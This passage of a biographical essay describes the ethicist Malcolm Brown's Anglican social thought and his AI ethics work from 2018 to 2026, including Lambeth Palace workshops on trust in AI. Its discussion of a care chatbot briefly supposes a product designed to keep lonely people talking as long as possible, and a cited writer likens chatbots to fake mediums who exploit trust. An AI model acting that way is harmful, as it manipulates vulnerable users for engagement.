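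In 2014 Brown had written that Catholic Social Teaching rests partly on a method "not fully accessible to Anglicans". At Lincoln he said that people need not be Roman Catholic to learn from it or take part in it. The two remarks are consistent if Anglicans can borrow the ideas but not the authority behind them. Atherton had complained that the teaching was "flavour of the month" among people who did not really know it and oversimplified it. Brown was open about the limits of his knowledge, but he used the teaching lightly, drawing on two concepts and offering no close reading of any papal document.

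Brown was more interested in what Anglicans could add, which he thought was a focus on place. After Henry VIII broke with Rome, the English spent decades in violent religious conflict. Under Elizabeth I they reached a settlement in which people worshipped with their neighbours, even those whose beliefs they suspected. Civil war broke this arrangement, and the Toleration Act of 1689 helped to restore it on wider terms. Brown concluded that living in the same place had kept people together despite their differences in doctrine, and that a country in the middle of "culture wars" could learn from this.

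The history was harsher than that. Elizabeth's laws fined people who stayed away from their parish church, and her government executed Catholic priests. The Toleration Act excluded Catholics. Neighbours sat in the same pews partly because the law required it. The modern Church cannot compel attendance and would not want to. Brown conceded that the model had weakened, since Anglicans now drive to churches where they agree with the sermon. His case would be stronger if he could show that a parish holds people together when they are free to leave.

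He argued that British politics was still stuck in a quarrel between the ideas of Clement Attlee, who built the welfare state after 1945, and those of Thatcher, and that state socialism and market capitalism had both weakened the ties between people. He recalled that William Beveridge, whose report on social security helped to create the welfare state, also wrote a report called *Voluntary Action*. Beveridge saw that the state could not meet every need, and that someone had to nurture the clubs, charities and neighbourhood groups that are bigger than a family and smaller than a government.

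Up to this point Brown agreed with Maurice Glasman, the Labour peer behind Blue Labour, who had spoken earlier in the series about the failings of liberalism. But Brown would not give up liberalism. He said liberal Christians remind everyone else that God loves each person equally, and that communities can become "toxic" to strangers and dissidents. In *After the Market* he had found liberal theologians of little help because they started from the individual. In the lecture he valued that focus on the individual as a check on the communitarian politics he favoured. This is the most persuasive part of the lecture, because he raises the main danger in his own proposal and says where the remedy would come from.

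Brown was less convincing on sexuality. He suspected that most members of the Church of England would support same-sex marriage but that a poll of the worldwide Anglican Communion would give a very different answer, so he concluded that a simple ballot could not settle the matter. But the existing rule stays in force while the two sides learn to live with each other, and the burden of that delay falls almost entirely on gay couples.

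Near the end of the lecture, Brown returned to the critics who say that the Church exists to save souls. He pointed out that many people without Christian belief value the Church of England, citing the journalist Simon Jenkins, who champions parish churches as signs of local identity, and George Orwell, who wrote about the Church with affection. Brown thought that people drawn to it as social "glue" might go on to "catch" the faith, so its civic work could lead people towards God. Neither Jenkins nor Orwell is an example of this, since Brown chose both as admirers who did not believe. He described much of the lecture as "imaginative speculation".

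## Work on artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

On 6 March 2018, two weeks after Brown's Blackburn lecture, the artist Leila posted a recorded conversation with him about artificial intelligence. She was on a residency at CenSAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic movements, whose members expect the world to end or change completely. The centre was about to hold a conference called "AI and Apocalypse". *Leila's Blog 12* (Leila, 2018) gives the topic of the conversation as what religious communities can contribute to the debate on AI ethics. Brown had met the same problem in industrial chaplaincy. The written post does not include his answer.

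Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, was much more explicit at the time. He sat on a House of Lords committee studying AI, and at the start of 2018 he listed his eight main issues in Church Times, whereas Brown published no such list. Croft was concerned about privacy, political persuasion and weapons, among other things, and doubted that people could still expect 20 years of education followed by 40 years of work.

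### A partner in Bath and a hub in Westminster

In February 2019 the Church of England joined a project to train AI researchers. The University of Bath (2019) announced that it would lead ART-AI, a doctoral training centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI, and one of 16 new AI training centres in the UK. ART-AI planned to recruit at least 60 doctoral students, beginning that September, and to train computer scientists alongside engineers and social scientists. The Church was one of more than 30 partners, including Rolls-Royce and the Financial Conduct Authority. The university did not say what the Church would contribute.

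By June 2024 Brown was a visiting lecturer at the centre, and according to ART-AI he now teaches ethics to postgraduate AI students in Bath's computer science department. He also sits on the independent board that monitors the centre's performance. The board's other members include people from defence research, cyber security, video games and the Cabinet Office, and Brown is the only member whose biography calls him an ethicist.

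Brown's AI group in Westminster, which WCCM calls a "hub", existed by July 2021, but its starting date and membership are not on record. The department did much of its work on AI with Equipping Christian Leadership in an Age of Science (ECLAS), a project that Durham and York universities ran with the Church. According to the Church of England, the Allchurches Trust gave ECLAS a grant in 2019 that let Kathryn Pritchard, a priest and research fellow, continue working with Brown's team on the public policy implications of AI and robotics.

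In January 2020, the Templeton Religion Trust gave ECLAS a larger grant of £3.4 million. The organisers hoped that up to half of all people training for ordination would eventually be able to discuss subjects such as AI on their courses. Brown, who had a supporting role, told the Church of England that the encounter between religion and science was "changing rapidly, as our work with ECLAS on Artificial Intelligence is showing", but he did not explain how it was changing.

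On 14 July 2021, Brown spoke about AI as "threat or promise" in a 90-minute online session for WCCM. The advertisement described technologies that seem cleverer than humans and seem to know more about us than we do. Its question was how we should think about the human person so that machines do not take over the things we cherish. The two descriptions raise different worries. Machines that outperform people threaten anyone who thinks human worth depends on intelligence, but even a machine that isn't clever can threaten people's privacy and freedom if it knows too much about them. The advertisement is unsigned, so the wording may be WCCM's, and it doesn't include Brown's answer.

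That November, ECLAS and Brown's department held a day on AI and ethics at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London residence. Bishops, senior Methodists and policy advisers discussed automation, racial bias and regulation. David Wilkinson, the principal of a Durham college, attended by steering a robot around the room from his office. St John's College, Durham, reported in *Androids, AI, and Archbishops* that he found this "much more incarnational" than Zoom. Its account does not mention Brown.

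### The General Synod on AI and work

Brown was still director when the General Synod debated AI and work in February 2024. Croft introduced the motion, which his diocese had brought. The Church of England (2024) reported that members overwhelmingly affirmed the dignity of purposeful work, "whether paid or unpaid". William Nye, the Secretary General, to whom Brown reported, provided the background note.

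In the Church of England's *The Future of Work* (2024), Nye recommended treating AI as a set of tools and concentrating on how people use them. His example was a chatbot that talks to lonely, housebound people. If managers assume that the chatbot meets a client's social needs, they can shorten the carer's visits. The carer then has time only for washing the client and bandaging ulcers, which robots do badly, while the chatbot takes over the conversation, the part of the job that most needs a person. Nye thought this outcome was avoidable and blamed it on crude economics, perhaps combined with too much optimism about technology. He concluded that the worst ethical problems come more from how people implement AI than from the technology itself.

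The example is good because no one in it intends harm and the damage comes from an ordinary budget decision. But it does not support so broad a conclusion. If a company designs a chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, something is wrong with the product before any care manager buys it. Brown's staff may have drafted the note, as they drafted much that other people signed, but it is evidence of the official position, not of his own.

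The motion also endorsed five principles from Fairwork, an Oxford University project that scores online work platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Nye reported that of 12 British companies Fairwork surveyed in 2023, one scored eight out of ten and four scored zero. The principles are much like middle axioms and share their limits. The Diocese of Oxford's *Data Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, discussing AI principles, warns that high-level ones "only take you so far" with new technologies.

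The Synod had asked for further advice on fair work, and the department's staff returned to the subject in the October 2025 issue of *Crucible*, a journal of Christian social ethics. In *AI and the Future of Work*, Will Fremont-Brown (2025) introduces articles by his colleagues Becky Plummer on work as a Christian vocation, Simon Cross on the gig economy and Pritchard on women's work. Malcolm Brown, a different person from Fremont-Brown, had left the department that January and did not contribute.

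### The 2024 workshop: a question of trust

Brown's fullest statement on record about AI is the one-paragraph abstract of his talk for a workshop at Lambeth Palace Library on 20 June 2024. Charles Larkin, director of research at Bath's Institute for Policy Research, chaired the day. ART-AI's advance notice, *AI, Ethics and Morality Workshop*, names only Larkin as organiser, but the centre later described him and Brown as co-organisers. The stated aim was to start a lasting "community of practice" that would bring ethics, technology and theology together and inform technologists, policymakers and religious leaders. Seven speakers gave short papers, and there were panel discussions in the morning and afternoon.

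Brown's abstract starts from a similarity between AI and religion. Both involve trusting something that people cannot prove or fully understand, and others can manipulate and abuse that trust. Churches have long and sometimes shameful experience of this, so he asked whether that experience could yield criteria for judging when an AI application deserves trust.

His first example was the Church's failures in safeguarding, the protection of children and vulnerable adults from abuse. Brown wrote that these failures have often arisen when ministers blur their own role with God's and seek trust in themselves instead of encouraging trust in God. He called this a confusion of message and messenger, and suggested applying the same distinction to AI products and the people who make them. For instance, someone who takes medical advice from a chatbot might be trusting the medical research behind the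 answer, the program that worded it or the company that sells it, and these can deserve very different amounts of trust.

Brown's second example came from the writer Baldur Bjarnason, who compared large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to the techniques of fake spiritualists. A fake medium makes remarks that would fit almost anyone, and the client reads personal meaning into them and comes away impressed. Brown asked whether the differences between mainstream religion and religious charlatanry could help people decide how far to trust a chatbot.

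The safeguarding example is stronger than the comparison with charlatans. It draws on what the Church has learned from its own failures, and it replaces a vague question about trusting AI with a more useful one about whom or what the user is trusting. The comparison with charlatans depends on a distinction that many of Brown's listeners at Bath might not accept. An atheist may think the vicar and the medium both offer comfort without evidence, and would need another reason to treat them differently.

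Another difficulty with the analogy is that people can test an AI system by giving it thousands of questions with known answers and counting its mistakes, but nobody can test God this way. For many everyday uses, an error rate is more informative than any lesson from church history. Brown's approach is more helpful where testing is hard, such as when a user cannot tell whose interests a system serves.

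Brown framed his main proposals as questions. ART-AI's later report, *AI, Ethics and Morality Workshop* (2024), lists the speakers and describes the discussion as lively, but does not include his answers. The organisers had said they would publish outputs from the day and that contributors could submit them to a special issue of the journal *Practical Theology*. Brown's biography for the workshop also mentions a chapter he co-wrote on AI and just war theory, but does not give its title or name his co-author.

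His view of the larger risks is not on record. The abstract does not discuss whether AI could cause mass unemployment, escape human control or threaten human survival. Other speakers came closer to these subjects. Isaac Sharp of Union Theological Seminary argued that visions of "transcendence or catastrophe" distract from more mundane harms. Esther Reed of Exeter University criticised false hopes that AI will solve problems of defence, and discussed weapons that operate without human oversight. Brown shared a platform with them, but that does not show whether he agreed.

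### Two meetings at Lambeth Palace in 2026

Brown and Larkin held a second meeting on 20 January 2026, this time at Lambeth Palace itself and with Jewish and Muslim speakers as well as Christians. In ART-AI's announcement, *AI Ethics & Faith Event*, they said that many people were working on AI ethics but interfaith perspectives had not yet received much attention. They also said the 2024 workshop had convinced them that thoughtful AI practitioners were "extremely open to theological perspectives" and saw a need for serious engagement with "pre-modern traditions of thought".

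This is a joint statement, so it is fair to take it as Brown's view as well as Larkin's. But the evidence for it is weak, because people who spend a day at Lambeth Palace Library hearing about moral theology are not a random sample of AI engineers. Stronger evidence would be a company changing a product because of something a theologian said, and the organisers gave no example of this.

The speakers included Croft, the rabbi and barrister Harris Bor, and Ramon Harvey, who teaches Islamic studies at Cambridge Muslim College. Rachel Free, a patent attorney with a degree in AI, spoke on the future of the technology. Another speaker, Ammon Matsuda, was a senior technology executive at the accountancy firm KPMG and a lay bishop in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. ART-AI credits Brown and Larkin with organising and chairing the day together in its later report, *AI Ethics & Faith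 Event at Lambeth Palace* (2026).

Brown was scheduled to give a 15-minute "Summary & Observations" near the end, after the panel discussion, and did not give a paper. The centre released a recording of his talk with the others in ART-AI's *Rewatch the AI Ethics & Faith Event* (2026), but without a transcript, and the centre's written report does not say what he concluded.

The third meeting took its subject from *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Pope Leo XIV presented it on 25 May 2026. Anna Rowlands, who had written the chapter on Catholic teaching in Brown's 2014 book, said at the launch that the encyclical warned of a growing "culture of power" in work, family, education and politics, and called for people to share that power (Rowlands (2026), in *Address by Anna Rowlands*).

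Brown and Larkin's conference on the encyclical was held at Lambeth Palace on 16 and 17 November. According to ART-AI's *AI, Ethics and Faith after Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), the organisers wanted to get from "moral leadership to action" through codes of practice and policies that people could implement. On the first day, speakers from several faiths and professions responded to the encyclical. Croft, by then retired as Bishop of Oxford, was scheduled to speak on using the whole range of Christian scripture to respond to technology. Bor's subject was whether a machine can judge a court case, approached through Jewish law, and Harvey's was an Islamic reading of the encyclical's third chapter.

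The second day continued the interfaith discussion and then turned to drafting. The programme listed Brown as facilitator of a workshop on a policy brief, followed by closing remarks with Larkin. He was running the kind of conversation he had recommended in *After the Market*, and once again was not listed to give a paper.

The policy brief was to say what faith communities need to do to help create citizens who understand technology and can make their own decisions about it. The organisers wanted it to fit the 2026 recommendations of the G20's interfaith forum and the British government's plans for digital services. The question was modest, but the participants could answer it with some authority. A parish or a mosque can run a class on how chatbots work and when to doubt them, but it cannot make a company explain how it trained one. A brief confined to this question would therefore leave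 others to address the companies' own duties. By early December, ART-AI's *News & Insights* page had a notice calling the conference "a successful 2 days", but did not list a policy brief.
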